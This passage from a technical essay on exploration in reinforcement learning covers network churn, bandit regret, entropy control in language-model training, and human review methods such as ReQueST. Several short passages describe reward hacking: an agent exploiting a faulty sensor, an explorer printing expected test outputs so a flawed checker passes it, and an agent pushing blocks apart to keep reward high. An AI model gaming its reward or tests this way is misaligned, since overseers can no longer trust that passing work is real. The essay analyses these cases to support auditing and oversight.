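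Churn also gives the agent more varied experience, even though the agent does not choose its actions for what they might teach it. Schaul and colleagues removed the 1% of moves that DoubleDQN normally makes at random after the first 2% of training, and the agent still learned well on many games. They then removed most of the churn from its behaviour by having it act with an older copy of the network, replaced only every 7,500 updates. This sometimes lowered the score when the random moves were kept, and performance collapsed on most games when they were removed too.

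Setting ε to zero in an agent like DoubleDQN removes only part of its exploration. The effect varies between agents. Without random moves, R2D2 seemed to explore too little on about half of the games, despite its high churn.

Schaul and colleagues think churn comes from noisy updates to a network in which every update can affect every state. To rule out changes in the data as the main cause, they repeated the frozen-policy experiment of Ostrovski and colleagues. The copy that continued training still changed its preferred actions at a high rate. Churn fell sharply when they froze everything except the network's last layer. In a preliminary test with an actor-critic agent, churn fell to zero as the learning rate was reduced to zero. Engineers could freeze layers or lower the learning rate to steady an agent's behaviour, but both limit what it can still learn.

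Churn can also slow learning. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, found churn in three common algorithms, PPO, TD3 and soft actor-critic. PPO is meant to limit how far the policy moves in each round of training, but it applies the limit only to states in the current batch. Churn can push the policy past the limit in other states without warning.

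Tang and Berseth's method, CHAIN, adds a penalty for changing the network's outputs on a second batch of states, and it improved returns on most of their tasks. On a simulated four-legged robot, a PPO agent with a network four times wider than usual scored about 4,900 with the penalty and 3,000 without it. These gains are compatible with the collapse that Schaul and colleagues saw, because CHAIN only reduces churn and leaves each algorithm's ordinary random exploration in place.

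### Random environments and unfamiliar states

An agent with κ at zero can reach new places by accident, even if it has stopped learning. In the standard version of Cliff Walking that Morere and Ramos used, the agent moved in a random direction with a probability of 0.01 at each step. Over 20 steps, that gives an 18% chance of at least one random move. They also tried a probability of 0.1, which raises the chance to 88%.

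In this more random version, even the ε-greedy agent appeared to solve the task, which suggests that some of the exploration came from randomness in the environment. The agent with separate values did only slightly worse than before. The additive agent did poorly, and Morere and Ramos could not explain why. An unusual trajectory therefore gives a supervisor only weak evidence that someone has left exploration on.

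In a state the agent has never visited, its task values are guesses, and it takes the action with the highest one. This choice can look like an experiment even though novelty played no part in it. Stopping exploration early makes these situations more common because the agent has seen less.

In a table, the guesses for untried actions are the starting values. If the designer set the starting task values high to encourage exploration, an agent with κ at zero will keep preferring untried actions until experience brings their values down. To switch exploration off completely, the engineer has to check both κ and the starting values of Q.

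### Stopping exploration and freezing the agent

Freezing an agent without first setting κ to zero can make it explore more persistently. In the earlier example, an agent with κ at 0.2 preferred action B to the more familiar action A. After about four visits, B's exploration value had fallen enough for the agent to return to A. If an engineer freezes the agent before then, B's exploration value stays fixed, and the agent takes B every time it reaches that state, even though it can no longer learn from doing so.

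Engineers can also freeze only the copy of the network that acts, while another copy continues to learn. People can then test each new copy before it replaces the old one. Schaul and colleagues found that an acting copy replaced about once every 1,000 updates still provided most of the exploration that churn produces, so an engineer who wants steady behaviour needs to replace it much less often.

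| What the engineer does | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Sets κ to zero in an agent with separate values | The preference for novelty | Learning from task reward, and churn if the agent uses a neural network |
| Sets κ to zero in an additive agent | New bonuses | The effect of old bonuses, until further learning removes them |
| Freezes an agent with separate values at κ = 0.2 | All learning | The same exploratory choices on every run |
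| Sets κ to zero, then freezes the agent | The preference for novelty and all learning | Errors in the task values, and chance events |
| Freezes only the acting copy | Changes to the policy that acts | Learning in the other copy |

### Exploration learned into the policy

Some agents have no exploration value to switch off because training has made exploration part of the policy. This happens when a policy network trains on an exploration bonus, but it can also happen when the agent trains on task reward alone. For example, meta-reinforcement learning trains one policy on many related tasks and gives it a memory that carries over from one attempt to the next, so it can adapt to a new task within a few attempts.

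Suppose a delivery robot trains in thousands of buildings. In each building, the desk is equally likely to be behind the left or the right door. The robot makes ten trips per building and gets a reward of 1 each time it picks the correct door. A policy that always goes left averages 5 per building. A policy that tries the left door, remembers the result and switches if it was wrong averages 0.5 on the first trip and gets 9 on the rest, for a total of 9.5. Training on task reward therefore favours the policy that experiments. Its first trip in a new building tests a door, and that test helps maximise task reward over all ten trips.

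This robot has no κ to set to zero. Freezing its parameters doesn't stop the experiments either, because the robot stores what it learns about a building in its memory, which still changes while the parameters are frozen. Clearing the memory only makes the robot start searching again. An engineer can block a door, or tell the robot which door is correct if the policy has an input for that information. Removing the tendency to search requires more training on tasks that don't reward searching, such as buildings where a sign always marks the correct door.

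### The price of stopping early

An agent that stops exploring too soon can settle on the wrong option permanently. A simple example is a bandit problem with two slot machines, where each play pays either 1 or 0. Suppose the better machine pays out 80% of the time and the worse one 50%, and a gambler tries each once and then always plays the one with the higher average. The probability that the better machine pays nothing on its first play and the worse one pays out is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. If that happens, the better machine's average stays at zero and the other's stays above zero, so the gambler never goes back to the better machine. The lecture slides *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* give the general result that, with this strategy, the expected number of plays on the worse machine grows in proportion to the total number of plays.

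Researchers measure such losses by regret, which is the reward lost compared with choosing the best option every time. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) works out the regret of a gambler who tries each of two machines N times and then commits to one for the rest of T rounds. After N tries, each average is off by roughly √(log T / N), so the total regret is at most about

N + T √(log T / N)

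The first term is the regret from exploring, and the second is the regret from committing to the wrong machine. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the best choice of N is T^(2/3), which makes the regret of order T^(2/3) as well. Over a million rounds, that is on the order of 10,000.

A gambler who adapts to the results does better. One method alternates between the machines until the evidence clearly shows which is worse, then drops that one. If this is still unclear after t rounds, the machines' average payouts differ by at most about √(log T / t), so alternating for that long adds at most about √(t log T) to the regret. The total regret is therefore of order √T, again leaving out logarithms, or about 1,000 over a million rounds. *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024) points out that exploration which ignores the results can only achieve regret of order T^(2/3), even if the gambler spreads it over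 the whole period as ε-greedy selection does.

The larger loss comes from fixing the length of exploration in advance, and stopping as such costs much less. Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016), in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, studied two options whose rewards vary around their averages with a standard deviation of 1. Their rule tries both options equally often and commits once the averages differ by more than

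√( 4 log(T / 2n) / n )

where n is the number of tries of each option. With T at 10,000, the required difference is about 0.40 after 100 tries of each and 0.08 after 1,000. This rule keeps regret to the order of √T.

Even so, over very long periods, the best rule that commits has twice the regret of the best rule that never does, because it cannot go back if the chosen option turns out to be disappointing. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) restates this lower bound and notes that it applies only if the algorithm samples in a fixed pattern before committing. Otherwise, an algorithm could put off committing forever and still count as one that explores first.

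These results come from very simple problems, and regret counts only task reward. A supervisor whose robot is damaging the building has a good reason to stop exploration even if later deliveries suffer. Without such urgency, the results favour basing the decision to stop on evidence rather than on a fixed number of episodes, and keeping the option to resume. The Taxi target uses evidence, but only about whether the policy is good enough, so an agent can reach it without having tried a much better route.

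Low regret during training can also conflict with a good choice at the end. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, considered a forecaster that explores for n rounds and then recommends one option. The simple regret rₙ is the gap between the average reward of the best option and that of the recommended one. If the regret during exploration grows no faster than some function ε(n), they proved that

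E[rₙ] ≥ (Δ/2) exp(−D ε(n))

Here Δ is the gap between the best and second-best options, and D is a constant that depends on the problem. The theorem applies when there are at least three options, each paying 0 or 1, whose average payoffs are all different and below 1. The bound holds for at least one ordering of the options.

A smaller ε(n) makes the right-hand side larger, so a forecaster that loses less while exploring has a higher minimum error in its recommendation. For the best low-regret algorithms, ε(n) is log n and the bound is (Δ/2)n^(−D). Multiplying the number of rounds n by ten then divides the bound by a fixed factor, whereas the expected error from trying all options equally often falls exponentially with n. This is because a low-regret algorithm tries poor options only about log n times, which leaves little evidence for the final comparison.

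Bubeck and colleagues contrast medical trials with product tests. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, regret during exploration should be low because the patients in the trial matter. In a test of face creams, only the product that goes on sale matters. A robot that learns in a simulator resembles the face-cream test, so engineers can let it explore widely before they switch exploration off. A robot that learns in a working hospital is closer to the medical trial. If its engineers keep κ low throughout training to avoid accidents, they should expect a less reliable policy at the end.

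The conflict appears only when the number of rounds, n, is large. For small or moderate n, Bubeck and colleagues found that algorithms designed for low regret can make better recommendations than equal sampling. Other algorithms are designed specifically to make a good final choice. The survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes one, successive rejects, which drops one option after each phase. Its expected error also falls exponentially with n.

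### Flaws the agent has already found

If exploration has led an agent to a flaw in the reward, stopping exploration does not remove the flaw and can make the agent exploit it more often. Suppose action A in the worked example gets its task value of 0.8 from a faulty sensor that registers deliveries that never happened, while B is a real delivery worth 0.5. With κ at 0.2, the agent chooses B because A has become too familiar. If a supervisor sets κ to zero to stop exploration, the agent switches to A.

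Repairing the sensor does not change the stored value of A. If A now earns nothing and ends the run, an agent with a learning rate of 0.1 has to try A five more times before A's value drops below 0.5. A frozen agent will keep choosing A indefinitely. If the agent learns from a replay buffer, the records of its old moves still contain the false reward and can push A's value back up, so engineers have to correct or delete those records too.

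## Exploration controls in the training of language models

Most language models have no separate exploration value, so there is no κ to set to zero. A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It explores by picking each token at random according to the probabilities it computes. The prompt and the text so far are the state, and the next token is the action. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, point out that the chosen token fully determines the next state, so all the randomness comes from the policy. In the cliff example, by contrast, a random push could take the agent somewhere new even with exploration switched off. A language model that always writes its most probable token gives the same answer to a prompt every time, unless it uses outside tools whose results vary.

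### Learning from groups of answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known result or code with tests. A common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model samples a group of answers, often 8 or 16, and the program scores them. GRPO then gives each answer an advantage:

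Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes tokens more probable if they are in answers with a positive advantage and less probable if they are in answers with a negative advantage. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct and get a reward of 1, and the other 12 get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58.

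If all 16 answers to a prompt are identical, they earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Removing all sampling variety therefore stops learning as well as exploration. The delivery robot could keep learning from task rewards with κ at zero, but GRPO has no setting that turns off exploration and lets learning continue.

Different answers don't help either if they all earn the same reward. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 answers has about a 15% chance of including a correct one, so the model learns nothing from most groups. DAPO, a widely used refinement of GRPO, filters prompts by how often the model solves them, and *ExTra* (2026) criticises it for discarding the hard problems entirely.

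*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) describes a training run that got stuck this way. A 7-billion-parameter model solved 60.8% of a set of mathematics problems at step 3,600 and 0.2% at step 4,000. Its answers had begun to reach the length limit without giving a final result. Almost every answer in a group was then wrong, which left the model little to learn from, and accuracy stayed near zero for the rest of the run.

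### Sampling temperature

The simplest control is the temperature τ, which works as in the softmax selection described earlier, except that the model's score for each possible token replaces the value estimate. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.6 changes them to about 0.97 and 0.03, and raising it to 1.5 changes them to about 0.81 and 0.19. An engineer can change the temperature at any time, and the change takes effect from the next token.

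It is hard to choose a good temperature. In *Look Inward to Explore Outward*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model at three fixed temperatures. Its average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 37.6% at 0.6, 38.5% at 1.0 and 39.6% at 1.2, but the best temperature differed between benchmarks and between model sizes.

Their method, IntroLLM, has the model set its own temperature as it writes. Before each token, a small added network reads the model's internal state and decides whether to change the temperature. If so, it draws a number z between 0 and 1 and sets

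τ = 0.6 + 0.9z

which keeps the temperature between 0.6 and 1.5. Training alternates between the language model and the temperature network, using the same task reward for both. The network learned to raise the temperature on harder problems and at words such as "assume" and "consider", where an argument can branch, and to lower it during calculations.

With IntroLLM, the 4-billion-parameter model reached an average accuracy of 40.9%. The best competitor, a preset schedule that lowered the temperature from 1.2 to 0.1, reached 39.7%. The gain was larger when the model had eight attempts at each problem. On three of the benchmarks, at least one attempt succeeded on an average of 73.5% of problems, compared with 69.2% for the best competitor. The most striking single result was 19.2% against 15.0% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, but the test has only 30 problems, so the difference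 is little more than one problem.

In IntroLLM, the model sets its own sampling temperature within limits that people choose. The temperature network stays active when the model is in use. An engineer could override it with a fixed value, but the model would then sample differently than it did in training. Zhou and colleagues warn that adaptive exploration may produce more incorrect or unsafe intermediate text where no reliable check exists, and they advise caution in safety-critical uses.

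### Why entropy collapses

Engineers usually monitor exploration through policy entropy. For a single token it is

H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 give 0.33, and 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.06. Training software averages this over the tokens of many answers.

Average entropy often falls sharply during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a pattern researchers call entropy collapse. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps, by which time it had stopped exploring.

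Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, derive an approximate rule for the effect of each answer:

entropy change ∝ −advantage × (log probability of the answer − a baseline)

Suppose the model writes a token that had a probability of 0.90, with one alternative at 0.10. If the answer is correct and training raises the 0.90 to 0.95, entropy falls from 0.33 to 0.20. If the answer is wrong and training lowers the 0.90 to 0.85, entropy rises to 0.42. Li and colleagues found that the model was consistently more confident in its correct answers, which gives the decreases more weight, even though the advantages in a GRPO group add up to zero.

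Raising the temperature only delays entropy collapse, according to *STARE* (2026). A more direct remedy is an entropy bonus, which adds the policy's entropy, multiplied by a coefficient, to the training objective. If the coefficient is too small, entropy still collapses, and if it is too large, the answers become too random. *PAEC* (2026) points out that the bonus encourages variety evenly throughout a long answer, although only some tokens decide which line of reasoning the model follows. The bonus also changes the policy itself, as additive bonuses do in other agents, so setting the coefficient to zero doesn't undo its past effects.

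Clipping limits also control exploration. In each round of training, GRPO stops rewarding further increases in a token's probability once that probability has grown by a set proportion, usually 20%. This lets a token's probability rise from 0.01 to only about 0.012, but from 0.90 to 1. DAPO raises the limit to 28%, which lets the probabilities of rare tokens in correct answers grow faster. A related method, Clip-Cov, withholds the small share of token updates that reduce entropy most.

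### Entropy targets and schedules

Engineers can also choose a level of entropy and have the training program maintain it. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) measured a model's entropy on 1,000 prompts before RLVR and used the result as a floor. During training, the program adjusted the entropy bonus to keep entropy near this level. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME still rose, and it ended higher than it did without the floor.

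The experiment with the floor suggests that models can improve without the loss of entropy that an earlier finding had suggested was necessary. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) summarises the earlier finding as a fitted curve, R = −a·exp(H) + b, where R is performance, H is entropy, and a and b are positive constants. On this curve, performance reaches its maximum, b − a, when entropy reaches zero. The experiment suggests that the curve describes what usually happens in training, and that models can depart from it and still improve.

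Entrocraft, a method by Li and colleagues, controls entropy by choosing which answers the model learns from. Before each update, it compares the current entropy with a target range. If entropy is too low, it discards the answers with positive advantages, which raises entropy. If entropy is too high, it discards the answers with negative advantages, and if entropy is within the range, it keeps all the answers. Entrocraft can move entropy to a new target within a few updates, so an engineer can schedule entropy in advance.

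Li and colleagues compared three schedules on a model with 4 billion parameters. One held the target at 0.5. The other two lowered the target range from 0.6–0.7 to 0.1–0.2, either linearly or along a cosine curve. Training became unstable after about 200,000 samples with the fixed target, but the model was still improving after 400,000 with the falling ones, and the linear schedule did slightly better. The researchers attribute the instability to a shortage of wrong answers. Once 15 of 16 answers are correct, an update meant to raise entropy depends on the one wrong answer.

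The table shows average accuracy on the 2025 AIME, in percent, as training continued. Clip-Higher is DAPO's raised clipping limit.

| Method | 100,000 samples | 200,000 | 300,000 | 400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 9.9 | 10.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| GRPO with Clip-Higher | 9.6 | 12.3 | 12.8 | 13.6 |
| GRPO with Clip-Cov | 10.9 | 12.5 | 14.2 | 15.0 |
| GRPO with Entrocraft | 13.1 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 16.2 |

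GRPO alone stopped improving almost immediately. On MATH-500, an easier set of problems, Entrocraft finished only about one point ahead of Clip-Higher. Clip-Cov led at 300,000 samples, but then its entropy grew too high and its accuracy dropped. In a shorter comparison, a plain entropy bonus made almost no difference, averaging 47.0% on three benchmarks, compared with 47.2% for GRPO alone and 53.5% for Entrocraft.

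### What entropy leaves out

Entrocraft lets an engineer control entropy closely, but entropy is a poor guide to whether exploration is useful. Yu and colleagues trained models of two sizes with six RLVR algorithms, once each, and found that the algorithms' ranking by entropy did not match their ranking by accuracy. One algorithm, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet the larger model trained with it still solved 71% of MATH-500.

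Part of the explanation is that the average mixes correct and wrong answers:

H = p₊H₊ + p₋H₋

Here p₊ and p₋ are the shares of correct and wrong answers, and H₊ and H₋ are the average entropies within each group. Suppose entropy is 0.2 in correct answers and 0.4 in wrong ones. If the model's accuracy rises from 25% to 75%, the overall average falls from 0.35 to 0.25, although neither group has become less varied. Yu and colleagues found that wrong answers had higher entropy in all 12 of the trained models they compared.

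High entropy doesn't guarantee a variety of ideas either, because a model can word the same solution in many ways. In *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, Punjwani and Goldblum measured both token entropy and the variety of solutions on the 2024 AIME. Training a small model with DAPO raised its entropy from 0.237 to 0.251, and training it four times as long raised it to 0.265. But the number of distinct solution approaches per answer fell from 0.100 to 0.096 and then to 0.091. An engineer watching only entropy would have thought exploration was increasing. A capable model can also influence what it samples, so low variety does not prove low ability.

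### Exploration-Distillation

Punjwani and Goldblum argue that strong exploration belongs in a separate model. Their method, Exploration-Distillation, trains an explorer with a novelty bonus and passes its best answers to a student. The explorer's reward is

r_correct + κ · r_novelty · [1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not] + r_length

The first term is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and the last is a penalty of up to 1 for answers close to the length limit. The novelty term applies random network distillation to the model's internal activations for the answer. Wrong answers earn no bonus, so every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one, however large κ is. When the researchers gave the bonus to all answers, training became unstable because the explorer could raise its reward by writing novel nonsense.

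A filter then selects answers that reach the correct final result, finish within a token limit and don't get stuck in repetition. For each problem it keeps only the shortest of these, up to 500 answers per round. The student starts from the explorer's original checkpoint, not its trained weights. It first learns to imitate the selected answers, in two passes, and then trains with ordinary DAPO. It never receives the novelty bonus. DeRL divides the work similarly, but its task policy learns from all of the explorer's moves, including the failures.

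The full version runs several explorers in parallel and repeats the process over several rounds, each starting from the previous round's student. In a four-round run, κ falls from 0.75 to 0.25. Each version of the method uses 200 reinforcement learning updates for exploring and 100 for the student, to match DAPO's total of 300.

The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks, in percent. The first number in each cell is the accuracy of a single answer (pass@1), and the second is the share of problems that at least one of 64 answers solves (pass@64).

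| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Ministral-3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 43.4 / 73.8 | 61.1 / 79.9 | 28.0 / 56.5 |
| DAPO | 45.6 / 74.6 | 62.6 / 81.1 | 29.6 / 60.1 |
| DAPO, four times as long | 47.3 / 76.2 | 63.6 / 82.8 | 30.9 / 62.4 |
| DAPO with novelty bonus | 45.1 / 74.4 | 62.2 / 80.8 | 29.2 / 59.2 |
| Exploration-Distillation, one round | 48.9 / 77.8 | 64.7 / 84.5 | 32.2 / 64.6 |
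| Exploration-Distillation, full | 51.8 / 83.0 | 66.5 / 87.6 | 34.8 / 72.6 |

A single round beat DAPO even when DAPO had four times as many updates. The full version raised pass@64 more than pass@1, so the students also solved a wider range of problems. The count of 300 updates excludes the imitation stage, but that stage used at most 500 answers per round, so the extra training can explain little of the gain. All three models are small, and the researchers trained them only on mathematics.

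Both the filter and the student's own reinforcement learning were needed to improve on DAPO alone. On the 2024 AIME, the smallest model scored 50.1% with DAPO alone. It scored 49.8% when it copied unfiltered answers before its DAPO stage, and also 49.8% when it copied filtered answers but skipped that stage. When it copied filtered answers and then went through the DAPO stage, it scored 52.8%.

Adding the novelty bonus directly to DAPO lowered pass@1 by about half a point on each model compared with plain DAPO. Models trained this way also got worse outside mathematics, scoring below their starting level on tests of general knowledge, logic and following instructions. Punjwani and Goldblum explain that the reward depends only on mathematical answers, so a model can lose unrelated knowledge without losing any reward, and nothing in training repairs the loss. The drops were modest, and the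 prediction that they would grow in larger training runs is speculation.

### A removable explorer or a lasting habit

A method can also separate the two roles within a single model. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *R²PO*, add a second output layer, called the rollout head, that adjusts the model's token scores during training:

sampling scores = ordinary scores + rollout head's adjustment

Training alternates between two stages. In the first, the program updates only the rollout head and rewards it for answers whose scores are rare in their group. In the second, it freezes the head, uses it to sample answers, and updates the rest of the model on the task reward. Engineers remove the head before deploying the model.

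The reward for the rollout head is one divided by the number of answers in the group with the same score. If 2 of 8 answers are correct, each correct answer gets 1/2 and each wrong one gets 1/6. If 6 are correct, each wrong answer gets 1/2. The head therefore learns to make mistakes on problems the model usually solves, which keeps the rewards in a group from all being equal. This tendency would be undesirable in a finished product, so it helps that the head can be removed.

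On MATH-500, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 45.6% when trained with R²PO and 42.2% with GRPO. The rarity reward does not seem to explain such gains. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the same model scored 80.7% with GRPO and 83.2% with R²PO, but 83.6% when the rollout head trained on the ordinary task reward instead of the rarity reward. Alternating which layers were frozen, without a rollout head, gave 82.2%, which is more than half of R²PO's improvement over GRPO.

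*Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) instead trains exploration into the model that people will use. It scores sets of answers rather than single answers. A second language model groups the answers to a prompt by their reasoning strategy. The score of a set is its average reward multiplied by its diversity, which is the number of different strategies divided by the number of answers. An answer's advantage is the average score of the sets that contain it, minus the average score of all sets.

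Suppose the model gives four answers to a problem. Three are correct and use the same strategy, and the fourth is wrong but uses a new one. The program scores every set of three:

| Set | Average reward | Diversity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three correct answers | 1 | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| Any two correct answers and the wrong one (three such sets) | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.44 |

The average score is 0.417. Every set that contains the wrong answer scores 0.444, so the wrong answer has an advantage of about 0.03 and becomes more likely. Each correct answer has an advantage of about −0.01 and becomes slightly less likely. GRPO would have given the wrong answer an advantage of −1.73.

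Orney and colleagues intend this effect, because a promising strategy may fail several times before it works. They show that an ordinary added bonus behaves differently. If an answer's diversity d lies between 0 and 1, and the model solves the problem with probability p, a wrong answer gains probability only when

d ≥ p/κ + average d

With κ at 0.5, training cannot reinforce wrong answers once the model solves the problem more than half the time. An added bonus therefore gives an engineer a coefficient that determines when this can happen. Poly-EPO has no such coefficient.

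Models trained with Poly-EPO used a growing number of successful strategies during training, while under GRPO the number began to fall after about 200 steps. GRPO models, with or without a diversity bonus, began to fall behind the untrained starting model at as few as 32 attempts per test problem, while Poly-EPO models kept improving with more attempts. These gains are useful when a reliable checker can pick out the correct answer. But an engineer who later wants a more predictable model has no separate explorer to remove. Lowering the temperature makes the answers less varied without changing the preferences the model has learned.

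### What separation protects

In Exploration-Distillation and R²PO, the exploration reward does not directly change the parameters of the model that people use, but the explorer's data do. With κ at 0.5, Punjwani and Goldblum's explorer gave an average of 12.6 different final answers to each 2024 AIME problem, and its student gave 9.9. With κ at 2, the explorer gave 23.6 and the student only 7.9, fewer than the starting model's 8.9. An engineer who changes the explorer's κ therefore also changes the student, and can make the student's answers less varied while making the explorer's more varied.

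The student also copies any behaviour that passes the filter. Suppose the task is to write a program, and the explorer finds that it can simply print the expected test outputs. The checker marks this answer as correct, so it receives the novelty bonus for being unusual. It then passes the filter, which may select it over a real solution because it is probably shorter. The student imitates it, then trains with the same faulty checker, which rewards the trick again. People could catch the trick by auditing the selected answers before the student trains on them.

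A milder version of the problem occurs in mathematics, where a model can reach a correct final answer through reasoning that doesn't support it. Punjwani and Goldblum found that the novelty bonus tended to make this mismatch more common, though the effect was small by the last round. Their filter checks only the final answer, length and repetition, so it cannot screen out such reasoning.

Wang and colleagues report some evidence that separation can protect against a flawed reward. Their reward for correct formatting did not penalise a model for opening extra blocks of reasoning, although the final test did. They inserted such blocks into successful answers for 10 training steps and then watched the next 100. The error rate rose to 0.875% under GRPO and stayed at zero under R²PO. The difference is small, the test had only 100 problems, and the disturbance was brief. A lasting flaw in the task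 reward would affect both methods, because R²PO also trains its main policy on that reward.

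## Inspecting what the agent tries

No exploration control can reveal a flaw in the task reward, because an agent that exploits the flaw is doing what the reward function rewards. People have to look at what the agent does. They can use a map of exploration values to see where the agent would currently gain most from exploring. They can also run new trajectories on exploration value alone or task value alone to see how the current agent behaves in each mode. The training log shows what the agent did while it was learning, under the settings that applied at the time.

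### Maps of exploration value

Morere and Ramos drew maps of this kind for EMU-Q on MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth in a valley until it can climb the hill on the right. The state is the car's position and velocity, so a two-dimensional map can show the exploration value U of every state. They drew the car's path on top.

In the first episode, the agent tried actions more or less at random and the car never left the valley. In the second, the agent found sequences of pushes that took the car out of the valley and into new states. In the third, it moved quickly through familiar states towards unfamiliar ones and reached the goal. The area of high exploration value shrank with each episode. Exploration values increased towards the unexplored states, so a viewer could see from any point on the map roughly where exploration would lead.

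A supervisor can use a map like this to spot problems before the agent acts. If a delivery robot's exploration values peak at the top of a staircase, an engineer can block the stairs before the robot gets there. But the map does not measure danger, and the engineer has to plot Q + κU to predict the robot's next move, because U alone does not determine it.

The MountainCar maps also show U for only one action, zero torque, although the torque can be anything from −1 to 1. EMU-Q computes the similarity of two actions a distance d apart as exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where ℓ is the length scale. Morere and Ramos set ℓ for actions to 10 on this task, which gives full torque to the left and full torque to the right a similarity of 0.98, so maps for other torques should look much the same. On the pendulum tasks they set ℓ to 0.3, which gives two torques a distance of 1 apart a similarity of only 0.004, so an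 engineer would need several maps.

Exploration values are harder to map for more complex robots. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, has 11 state dimensions and 3 action dimensions. A flat map can show only two of these 14 at a time, with the other 12 held fixed, and there are 91 possible pairs. For an agent that sees camera images, engineers could instead list the recorded states with the highest exploration values, but that list would leave out states the agent has never seen.

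### Fresh trajectories in one mode

An engineer can avoid the problem of dimensions by running the agent on one kind of value and watching where it goes. Its behaviour in such a run can differ from anything in the training log. As in the DEEP example, a robot that combines the two incentives may usually take a corridor that it would not favour under either one alone, and an engineer who checked only the separate modes could miss this. Even a new run at the κ used in training may not match the log, because the agent's values have changed since the earlier episodes and chance events will differ.

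The engineer also has to decide whether the agent should keep learning during an exploration-only run. If it does, the exploration value of each place falls as the agent visits it, so the agent moves on to somewhere new, as it would in training, but the run also changes the agent that the engineer wanted to inspect. If learning is off, the agent can circle between the same few places, like the frozen agents described earlier. The engineer can avoid both problems by running a copy of the agent with learning switched on.

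Every inspection run with a physical robot has real consequences. An exploration-only run is especially risky because it ignores the task value, which holds all the penalties the robot has learned. If a robot avoids a ledge only because falling reduces its reward, it has no reason to avoid the ledge in exploration-only mode, and if it has seldom been near the ledge, it will go there because the area is novel. Task-only runs are safer but still take time and can cause accidents. The stopping test on Taxi, for example, used five test runs for every training run, which is practical in a small grid but would be slow and risky in a hospital.

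### Reviewing simulated behaviour before the agent acts

People can avoid these risks by reviewing behaviour in a simulator first. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces a method for this called ReQueST. It assumes that the user can recognise good and unsafe behaviour but has not written a reward function. A program first learns a simulator from recorded data. It then generates trajectories, the user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and the program trains a reward model on the labels. This cycle repeats until the user is satisfied with the reward model, and an agent uses the model to act in the real environment only after that.

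The program chooses each trajectory τ to maximise

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J measures how useful the user's labels would be, p is the trajectory's probability according to the simulator, and λ here sets the weight on realism, not on exploration. ReQueST uses four versions of J. One looks for behaviour on which several reward models disagree, and another looks for behaviour unlike anything the user has labelled. A third looks for the highest predicted reward, which exposes cases where the reward model wrongly approves of something. The last looks for the lowest predicted reward, so that the user sees plenty of unsafe behaviour. The program is therefore exploring on purpose, but only in simulation.

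In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. It started far from the trap during training and close to it in the final test. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state without visiting any, and its agent never entered the trap. With methods where the user labelled only real behaviour from training, the reward models never learned about the trap, and the agents failed 75% of the time. Early on, ReQueST's reward model wrongly predicted high rewards for going straight past the goal. ReQueST showed this behaviour to the user, who labelled it neutral, and this corrected the mistake.

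The "user" in these experiments was a program that knew the true reward. The navigation test also used a hand-written simulator and let the program place the agent anywhere in a single step, so it provides little evidence about errors in a learned simulator. On a car-racing game with a learned simulator, Reddy and colleagues found that freely invented trajectories were incomprehensible, so they had to start each one from a real state and keep to what the simulator predicted would follow. The simulator learned from random driving in the real game, so some unsafe behaviour could happen before any review.

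*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST with real people. The agent had to collect three apples in a 3D arena, seeing only what was in front of it. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arena while trying to avoid danger, and their recordings were used to train the simulator. Contractors spent another 10 hours judging simulated clips, drawing a curve to show how good each moment was instead of picking labels.

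In arenas with an open edge, training with ReQueST led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls than training a standard agent. Even in the best case, the standard agent fell more than 900 times before it learned to stay on. All the falls in ReQueST's training happened because contractors made mistakes while exploring. The ReQueST agent ate two apples on average, while the standard agent learned to eat all three.

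In a second set of arenas, the distance between two blocks determined the standard agent's reward. The agent learned to push the blocks apart, which kept its reward high without any apples. Only the ReQueST agent could do the task, because people had marked contact with the blocks as bad.

Simple feedback like the original labels worked poorly. Only about 10 of the first 500 clips showed an apple disappearing, so the reward model had very few examples of success, and the agent barely managed to eat one apple.

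### Errors in the simulator

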